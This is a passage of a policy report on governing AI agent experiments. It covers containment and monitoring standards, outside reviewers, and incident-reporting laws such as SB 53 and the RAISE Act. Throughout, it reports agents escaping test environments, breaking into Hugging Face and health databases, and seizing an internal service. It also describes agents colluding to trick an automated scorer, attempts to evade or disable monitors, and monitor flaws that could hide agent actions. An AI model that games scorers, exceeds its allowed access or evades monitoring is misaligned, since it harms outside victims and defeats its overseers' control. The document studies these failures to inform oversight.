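| Isolation | Test every outside connection in the 24 hours before a run | No agent can reach a system the operator hasn't approved |
| Monitoring | Use live monitoring on every run and keep the logs for a year | Detect at least 95% of simulated incidents |
| Stopping a run | Keep a named person on duty throughout | Stop all agents within 15 minutes of an alert |

The figures are only illustrations. The prescriptive version is better for isolation because an inspector can confirm that the operator ran the test. Staff can rehearse monitoring and stopping, so the performance versions are better for those. By the rule of three, a monitor that catches 60 simulated incidents in a row probably misses fewer than 5% of incidents like those. An operator could run 60 simulations in days, whereas 300,000 clean runs might take years. Under a performance standard, operators could also switch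 to better monitoring software without waiting for officials to rewrite the rule.

Such drills can only simulate behaviour that people have thought of. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI has tested its monitors against recorded incidents as well as simulated ones, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors. AISI has been attacking frontier companies' internal monitors to find weaknesses, and in July 2026 it wrote that problems remained unresolved. An inspector should therefore bring some simulated incidents that the operator has not seen.

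Poor detection is also the basis of a broader objection to containment standards. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that labs rushed to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, while their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. This is a serious problem for any standard that relies on a clean record. If a monitor catches only half of all incidents, 300,000 runs without an alert show only that the incident rate is below 1 in 50,000, and if the monitor doesn't work at all, those runs provide no evidence about the rate.

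Inspectors can find some containment flaws, such as an open connection, before any agent uses them. Isolation would still be necessary even with better detection. The malicious code that Mythos 5 published during an Irregular test ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, so even a prompt alert might have come too late for some of them. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the NCSC's technology chief drew a similar lesson from AISI's incident, warning that detection after the fact will not be enough and calling for real-time oversight and response plans. A standard should require both isolation and live monitoring, and if the monitor fails during a run, the operator should have to stop the agents until it works again.

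## Arranging review by outsiders

Containment rules are much more useful if someone other than the operator checks them. The reviewer could be a committee set up by the lab, an auditing firm, a non-profit, a government institute or a licensing agency. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommends that outside reviewers have sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources. Reviewers also need to work quickly, because test periods are short, and to have the power to refuse an experiment, because otherwise they can only advise.

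### Five possible reviewers

| Reviewer | Independence | Competence | Access | Speed | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal committee with outside members | Weak, because the lab appoints it | Good on the lab's own systems | Whatever the lab shows it | Days | Only if the lab grants it |
| Paid auditor | Weak if the lab chooses and pays it | Varies by firm | Set by contract | Fast, with enough staff | None, unless a law requires its approval |
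| Non-profit evaluator | Better, but the lab can turn it away | High, with few staff | Set by agreement | Days to months | None |
| Government institute | Free of the lab's money but exposed to politics | High | Voluntary at present | Weeks | None at present |
| Licensing agency | Potentially strong | It would have to recruit experts | Set by law | Probably slow at first | Yes |

An internal committee with outside members is the closest equivalent to a biosafety committee. In 2024, OpenAI gave its board's safety committee the power to delay releases, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, chaired it. A committee like this can meet quickly and already knows the company. But the power to delay releases is little help against the dangers of a test run months before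 any release.

A paid auditor can usually supply more people. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The client decides how much of the work to publish, unless the contract or a law provides otherwise.

Non-profits have more freedom to publish, but they depend on the lab for access. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though labs give it access to their models and credit to run them.

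Government institutes have public money and can work with classified information. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. CAISI later agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Cybersecurity Dive reports that officials from across the government can take part in the testing, sometimes in classified settings.

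These agreements produce useful findings about models and products. But testing before release comes too late to prevent accidents in a lab's own experiments, and voluntary agreements can lapse. An institute's access can also depend on foreign governments. This autumn the Trump administration lifted a block on sharing American models with AISI, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

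A licensing agency would be the only one of the five with a legal right to enter a lab and refuse an experiment. TVN24 reports that researchers from 34 countries have called for a new body to set security standards for the whole industry. Registration can be slow, as it has been under the Select Agent Program, and the agency would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as everyone else.

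The agency could license operators and keep the power to refuse, accredited outside reviewers could do most of the technical work, and the lab's own committee could handle the lower tiers. This division seems the most workable, provided that the agency, not the lab, assigns the outside reviewers.

### What a reviewer needs at each stage

Before a run like the three-day cyber test with 20 agents, the reviewer needs the plan and the risk assessment. These should cover the model, its tools, the permitted targets, the latest isolation test and the conditions for stopping. The reviewer also needs the record of earlier runs. The warnings of May and June, for example, would have given a reviewer good reason to demand a fresh isolation test before OpenAI's July evaluation, even if the plan looked sound.

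During the run, the reviewer needs to receive live alerts at the same time as the operator's staff do. Most alerts will be false alarms, but someone outside OpenAI who received the 27 June alert might have questioned the decision to let the run continue. If the reviewer has no power to stop a run, the rules should at least require that such a disagreement go straight to a senior manager.

After an incident, the reviewer needs complete transcripts and interviews with staff. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed after the attack on Hugging Face that companies log every incident in which agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them closely.

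The investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agents deceived anyone, colluded or would have gone further in other circumstances. Then they would look for causes, such as particular training runs that may have rewarded the behaviour, and ask whether the developer's planned repairs would address them.

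This takes a lot of access. Investigators would run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff, and use AI classifiers to search the training data for earlier examples. In the most thorough version, researchers would remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

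METR's questions are mostly about the model. A regulator would also want to know who saw each alert, why they let the run continue and when they told the victims. The regulator's questions matter at least as much for the 2026 incidents, because several involved errors that people could have caught.

### When the client pays

In September, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and six days later it named the consulting company Accenture as the first. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will be able to watch training, follow decisions and speak directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how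 they should report it.

Anthropic will pay for the work, and it has other business with Accenture. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

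On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. Its minimum conditions, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, because it sells Claude to its clients and could lose business if its evaluators report that Claude is unsafe.

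In Accenture's defence, it has many other clients, and its reputation would suffer if it missed something serious. The agreement is not exclusive. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic plans to add other evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers. But Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture has a commercial partnership with OpenAI too. More clients of this kind would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but not independent of the industry.

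A contract can also meet the letter's condition on payment and still leave the reviewer with a financial interest in the findings. Suppose a reviewer earns $20 million a year from a lab and hopes to renew the contract. Even if the fee is the same whatever the findings, the reviewer will know which findings would help with the renewal.

Unpaid evaluators face suspicion too. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent, since it has ties to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. METR says that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already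 crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement doesn't rule out bias, but it is better evidence of METR's independence than its statement about funding.

A regulator should be suspicious if the reviewer has other contracts with the lab, or if the lab chooses its own reviewer and the reports never contain anything the lab would dislike. Anthropic itself says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A levy on the labs could provide pooled funding, as long as someone other than the labs assigned the reviewers. The money would still come from the industry, but no lab could reward a lenient reviewer with another contract.

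### When the scope is too narrow

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, two months after Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms. Apollo Research will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after training. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

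Some of this work could be very valuable, and no law required OpenAI to allow it. But the assessors can see much less than an employee can. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. Apollo's terms also let OpenAI withhold information for technical or security reasons, or to protect intellectual property.

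Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. An employee who isn't on the approved list can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to the NPR report carried by WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to talk to more people, that the industry has no standards for this work, and that OpenAI expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

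The approved list is a serious limitation because it may omit the employee who ignored a warning, or whose warning a manager ignored. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, he thinks they may discourage others from speaking freely. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more.

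Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. As he describes them, none focuses on whether test environments are sealed, although poor sealing was one of the main failures of the summer. A lab could receive four favourable reports and still have a badly isolated sandbox.

Reviews timed to model releases can miss even more, because a lab may use a model internally for months before selling it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, argued for governing such internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* offers one solution. It assessed each participating company rather than a single model, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and let METR study their most capable internal models.

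Readers can easily spot a narrow review if the report states its scope. The reviewer should list what it asked to see, what the lab refused and which questions it could not answer. A law could also set a minimum scope that includes the test environment and any incident since the last review, and forbid labs from punishing employees who speak to the reviewer.

### When the lab controls what becomes public

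METR's early work shows how little an outside reviewer may be able to say. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude should not count as audits. METR worked under confidentiality agreements, so it had no right to share its findings outside the labs, and it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

By 2026, METR could see and publish much more, though the terms varied a lot.

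| METR's review | What the reviewers saw | What the lab could remove | Could they disclose the redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, published in August | Records of agents' behaviour, over six days at OpenAI | Non-public information | Yes |
| OpenAI's monitoring, published in October | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Sensitive information | No |
| Anthropic's section on misalignment, published in October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Any part, or the whole review | They stated that there were none |
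| AI research at Anthropic, published in November | A private risk report and extensive internal data | Any non-public information | Yes |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI controlled the investigators' access. According to Mother Jones, they initially had two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice. OpenAI also decided what counted as the incident. The report by Wijk and colleagues lists 26 June to 13 July as its scope, but their shorter summary says OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July. The narrower period leaves out the 27 June alert, one of the most important facts for judging the company's conduct.

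The investigators could publish their conclusions and say where redactions mattered, so in August the public got an account of the agents' behaviour that did not come from OpenAI alone. But they could examine the case only because OpenAI agreed. In a *Guardian* article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a federal investigator with the power to compel documents and testimony. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can bring in outside experts. A similar investigator for AI could bring in METR to do this kind of work without the lab's permission.

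METR and Redwood worked under different terms when they studied OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two groups could not independently disclose redactions and had not verified OpenAI's claim to have fixed the flaws in its production safeguards. Readers of the summary therefore have to trust OpenAI about whether the monitoring now works.

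The October review of Anthropic's risk report had the weakest formal terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could veto publication and that the reviewers relied only on the company's own internal report. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have learned of it.

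METR had better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR was free to give its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a reasonable compromise for commercial secrets, but readers can't check METR's reasoning.

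Apollo's agreement with OpenAI takes a similar approach to interviews. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

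A law could improve on all these agreements by requiring that the full report go to a regulator and a redacted version to the public. The reviewer could always disclose that redactions exist and how they affect the conclusions. Readers also need to know how thorough a review was. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits, ranging from a short audit to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Labeling each review with its level would discourage a lab from presenting six days of work as a full audit.

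### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a lab runs 1,000 experiments a year and a proper review of each takes 40 hours, for a total of 40,000 hours. A full-time reviewer has about 1,650 working hours a year after holidays and training, so the lab would need about 24 reviewers. Reviewing only the riskiest 5% would take 2,000 hours, or about 1.2 reviewers. The other tasks in the table, whose figures are also invented, would add to this.

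| Task | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 experiments in advance | 40,000 | 24 |
| Review the riskiest 50 in advance | 2,000 | 1.2 |
| Watch for alerts during those 50, at three days each | 3,600 | 2.2 |
| Check 48 of the other 950 afterwards, at 10 hours each | 480 | 0.3 |

Prior approval for every experiment would therefore need 24 reviewers for one lab and 120 for five labs of the same size, not counting the people needed to watch the runs. Prior approval for the riskiest 5%, with live alerts and some spot checks, would need about four reviewers per lab. Watching the runs takes more time than approving them, because someone has to be available day and night.

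The average of 1.2 reviewers would also be too few when many experiments arrive together. That many reviewers could get through about one experiment a week, so if the lab submitted six risky experiments at once before a release, the last would wait about six weeks, longer than many rounds of testing take. Four reviewers could clear the same queue in about two weeks. An approval rule therefore needs spare reviewers for busy periods. Labs could share these reviewers, since the labs are unlikely to be equally busy at the same time.

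Narrow approval works only if someone sorts the experiments correctly. If the lab wrongly classified three dangerous experiments as routine, a random check of 48 out of 950 would have about a 14% chance of finding at least one of them. A regulator could do better by concentrating on experiments that scored just below the cut-off. It should also penalise a lab for misclassifying experiments, because spot checks will miss most errors.

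Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Even at $500,000 a year each, 24 reviewers would cost $12 million a year, while Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Skilled people are harder to find. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it was struggling to hire enough researchers.

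The shortage already affects the quality of reviews. Mother Jones reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents less reliable than human researchers. Readers should be cautious about a review's conclusions if the reviewers had a very small team, had a backlog or relied heavily on AI summaries.

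Training more reviewers will take years. In the meantime, reviewers would save some time by approving shared environments instead of single runs. Ordinary security engineers could also do much of the work of inspecting networks and shutdown drills, and they are easier to find than experts on how AI models misbehave.

### When the reviewer causes the incident

Two of the organisations behind the 2026 incidents, AISI and Irregular, were evaluators themselves. Neither expertise nor public funding guarantees good containment.

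An evaluator that runs experiments should therefore meet the same containment standard as a lab, and someone else should review its plans. Regulators should worry about an evaluator that can't produce a recent isolation test, that uses one environment for many clients without checking it, or that investigates its own accidents. AISI's talks with METR about an independent review are a good start. But METR lists AISI as a partner, so a reviewer without such ties would be better. Another country's institute could be the reviewer if it doesn't work closely with AISI.

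Evaluators can also do harm by leaking what they see. The Straits Times reports that AI companies fear people working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. During the monitoring review, OpenAI escorted the two researchers on site and gave them company devices that never left the building. Those precautions are sensible, and they interfere with a review much less than letting the lab choose whom evaluators may interview.

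## Reporting duties and powers to stop experiments in law

Most of the outside reviews in 2026 happened because a lab agreed to them. As of December 2026, none of the main American and European AI laws requires a lab to get outside approval before starting an agent experiment. These laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report certain accidents. Of the American laws, only California's SB 53 already binds developers. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

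### What binds a lab before release

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, have extra duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from their internal use of models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

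These duties begin before release, but the state has no say over individual experiments. Each developer writes its own framework and has to follow a rule about sandboxes only if its framework includes one. If it does, breaking that rule violates the statute. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise companies to promise little.

Organisations that only test other people's models are not frontier developers under SB 53, so Irregular, Trajectory Labs and AISI would have no duties under it. A developer must still report any qualifying incident that involves its own models. Lending a model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer need not publish a transparency report at that point.

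New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a set of amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's definitions but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement only identifies the company, its owners, offices and contacts, so the requirement falls short of a licence. Companies that don't file risk a penalty of $1,000 a day. The responsible office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could probably require more information about incidents without passing another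 law.

Illinois adopted its own version, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in July 2026. The Act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, so a lab with a badly sealed sandbox could pass unless its framework made promises about sandboxes. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the developer can redact the report it sends to the state.

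In September 2026, California passed two more laws about the people who check AI systems. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating expert "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to use one. The second requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not sell or conduct the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Both laws could improve the supply of competent reviewers, but neither requires developers to give them access.

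The EU's AI Act is harder to apply to experiments because Article 2(8), in the copy kept by AGORA, exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider puts it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The Act requires evaluations of the most capable models but exempts much of the testing before release.

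The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which means planned trials outside a laboratory. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes these trials as temporary, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. It also warns that the boundary between laboratory development and real-world testing is often blurred. An agent that gets out of a sandbox by accident is hardly part of a planned trial. Deliberately giving an agent internet access is closer to one, but the strangers it meets online haven't agreed to take part.

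Apollo Research argues that the EU AI Act could apply once a company uses an AI system internally, or once someone in the EU uses what the system produces. On that reading, the Act would cover a lab that uses an unreleased model to work on its own software, but not a lab that is only testing the model. Regulators and courts may interpret the Act differently.

Once a model is on the market, the exemption for earlier testing no longer applies. Providers of the most capable models must then report serious incidents without undue delay, whether or not they sign the general-purpose AI code of practice. The code, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

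| Law | Who it covers | Do internal experiments count? | What they report, and how fast | Outside review | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Mostly not before the model reaches the market | Serious incidents, within two to 15 days under the code | Expected in some cases under the code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
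| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes, if the incident meets a narrow definition | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Not required, but developers must disclose how far they used it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | The same incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
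| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in New York | Annual audit from 2028 | Civil penalties, with a separate cap for later violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (phased in by 2029) | AI auditors | Not applicable | Designated organisations report on their methods each year | Developers may choose it | An auditor can lose its designation or registration |

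Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts New York's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, but the legislative text allows up to $3 million for each violation after the first.

Even $3 million is small for these companies. In the earlier worked example, better monitoring cost $2 million a year, twice California's maximum fine for one violation. A European fine could be far larger, since 3% of a €20 billion turnover is €600 million. California's penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has to report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

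### What Congress is considering

Four federal proposals would add to these laws or replace parts of them. None had passed by early November 2026, when Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described Anthropic's draft as one of several competing proposals in Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced.

The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to a reporting duty for experiments. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 25 June. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours. It would also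 choose which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds, in consultation with developers.

The AI Kill Switch Act was unveiled on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*).

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on its terms. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators had not published the bill's text and still disagreed about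 who should run the safety tests.

Anthropic's draft would make large developers test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and report any imminent risk of the kinds the draft lists within 72 hours. This is more outside review than any American statute now requires. The power to halt a model is much narrower and would apply only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control threatened more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

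The White House accord of September 2026 is not law. The six companies that signed it committed to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. A company that breaks these commitments has broken a promise to the president, but the accord itself does not let an agency fine the company or give a court an order to enforce. It also sets no legal deadline for reporting an accident.

### Two test cases

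SB 53 requires reports only of a "critical safety incident", and it recognises four types:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get past controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

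A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York and Illinois use the same definitions.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it fits neither of the types that require death or injury. The statute counts data as property, but the losses were two weeks of staff time and some copied code and credentials, far below the $1 billion needed for a catastrophe. The remaining type is deception, the only one that requires no harm. SB 53 can therefore cover a breach without injury, but only if a model deceived its developer or the damage reached $1 billion.

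California's attorney general could make a reasonable case that OpenAI's agents met the statute's test. They communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and their goal was to trick the automated scorer. OpenAI could reply that a scorer isn't a safety control, that breaking into a computer is different from deceiving its owner, and that the attack did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The statute excludes deception in an evaluation meant to elicit it, but ExploitGym measures hacking, so that exclusion probably wouldn't help OpenAI. The case for reporting seems slightly stronger, but a company is unlikely to report quickly if its lawyers have to work through these questions first.

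The date on which the reporting period starts is just as uncertain. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on about 20 July, but on 5 July it had found that agents had taken control of an internal service. If their methods included deception, that discovery could have started the reporting period before the attack. The table applies each rule as if it had been in force and the event had qualified.

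| Rule | Does Hugging Face qualify? | Report due if the clock started on 5 July | Report due if it started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | Arguable, on deception only | 20 July | 4 August |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | Arguable, on deception only | 8 July | 23 July |
| EU code, five days for a serious cyber breach | Possibly, if the model was already on the EU market | 10 July | 25 July |
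| AI Incident Reporting Act, seven days | Probably, depending on the thresholds | 12 July | 27 July |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before every deadline in the last column. Under the deadlines in the 5 July column, a 72-hour report would have reached the state three days before the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July, while California's report would have arrived a week after it ended. A shorter deadline can give a regulator time to prevent an accident, provided the law also requires labs to report warning signs.

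California's complaint against OpenAI also alleges that agents gained access to government databases with sensitive health information. This case is weaker under the state laws because exposing medical records, though it can do lasting harm, is not bodily injury in the ordinary sense. If an agent had altered a record and a patient had received the wrong drug as a result, the incident might qualify as a loss of control that caused injury. If the alteration put a patient in imminent danger, the developer would have only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Without such an injury, the state would again have to show that the agent deceived the developer. An agent that lied only to the database's operator would not meet the definition.

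For the health databases, the reporting deadline would be counted from when the developer discovered the intrusion, however late that was. If OpenAI had discovered the access on 1 October, a report would have been due by 4 October under the New York and Illinois rules and by 16 October in California. If it had never looked, no report would have been due. Ordinary data breach laws don't reliably solve this problem, because they usually put the duty to report on the organisation that holds the records, which may not know about the intrusion.

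New York's original list of safety incidents fitted these cases better. It included a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The March amendments replaced the list with California's definition. The earliest break-in that Anthropic has disclosed happened the following month.

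A better rule would require labs to report any experiment in which an agent gains unauthorised access to a system outside its test environment, or seriously attempts to. That would cover Hugging Face, the health databases, AISI's July runs and the requests to Epoch's website, without anyone having to argue about deception or count injuries. The rule would need an exception for ordinary reading of public web pages, or labs would have to report thousands of harmless visits.

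### Choices in designing a reporting duty

New York and Illinois register developers, but no state registers experiments. Reporting only incidents is less work, but without a count of experiments the regulator can't calculate the incident rate. A lab could file one line a month for each test environment, rather than a form for every run, giving the models, the kind of network access and the number of runs. If one client of a contractor like Irregular found a fault in an environment, the regulator could then see at once which other labs had used it.

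The state laws mostly don't cover near misses, apart from the rule on deception. The agent that wrote scripts to copy OpenAI's emails but never ran them harmed no one, and the alert of 27 June came before any known damage outside the company. Knowing about both events would have helped a regulator. But requiring a full report of every odd event would make the useful reports hard to find. If a lab did 140,000 runs and 1% raised an alert, it would have to file 1,400 reports. A law could require prompt reports when an agent leaves its environment or takes over part of it, and a quarterly count of everything less serious.

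All three states keep incident reports confidential by exempting them from public records laws. This should make companies more candid, but it gives the public very little information. California will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. There are so few frontier developers that readers may still be able to identify the companies involved. The reports can also lack detail. California's form asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

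The reporting rules in the three laws don't require a developer to tell the victim. A state official could read about a break-in while the company whose password the agent took is still using that password. The official may pass the report to other public bodies, but the statutes don't mention the organisation that was harmed. A reporting law for experiments should require developers to notify that organisation first. Twenty-four hours from discovery is a reasonable limit, since a victim needs only a few facts to start changing passwords and checking logs.

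Companies also need a reason to report doubtful cases. SB 53 excuses a false statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it doesn't lower the penalty for a company that reports its own mistake. In American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule for AI could waive the fine for a containment failure that the operator reports on time, as long as it doesn't cover reckless tests or stop victims from suing. Without those limits, a lab could avoid paying for an accident just by reporting it.

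Employees, by contrast, risk losing their jobs. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who tell the authorities about a serious danger or a violation, and it makes large developers set up an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices strange traffic may not qualify, although other California law protects people who report lawbreaking. Contractors' staff have even less protection, because the whistleblower section covers only employees. That section defines a critical safety incident more broadly than SB 53's reporting rules do. For example, it includes a theft of model weights that causes only property damage, which the company doesn't have to report.

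Reports could also help attackers if they explain how an agent got in. The state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Incident reports could give the regulator and the victim the technical details immediately, and give the maker of any faulty software what it needs to fix the flaw. The public would learn who was affected, what the agent did, how long detection took and what the operator changed. The technical details could be published once the flaw was fixed. Selective sharing proved unworkable for the H5N1 papers, but far fewer people usually need to know about a software flaw.

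### Who could stop an experiment

None of the three states' frontier AI laws directly empowers an official to stop an experiment. Their main sanction is a civil penalty after a violation. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but this power has little effect on a model that only its developer is using.

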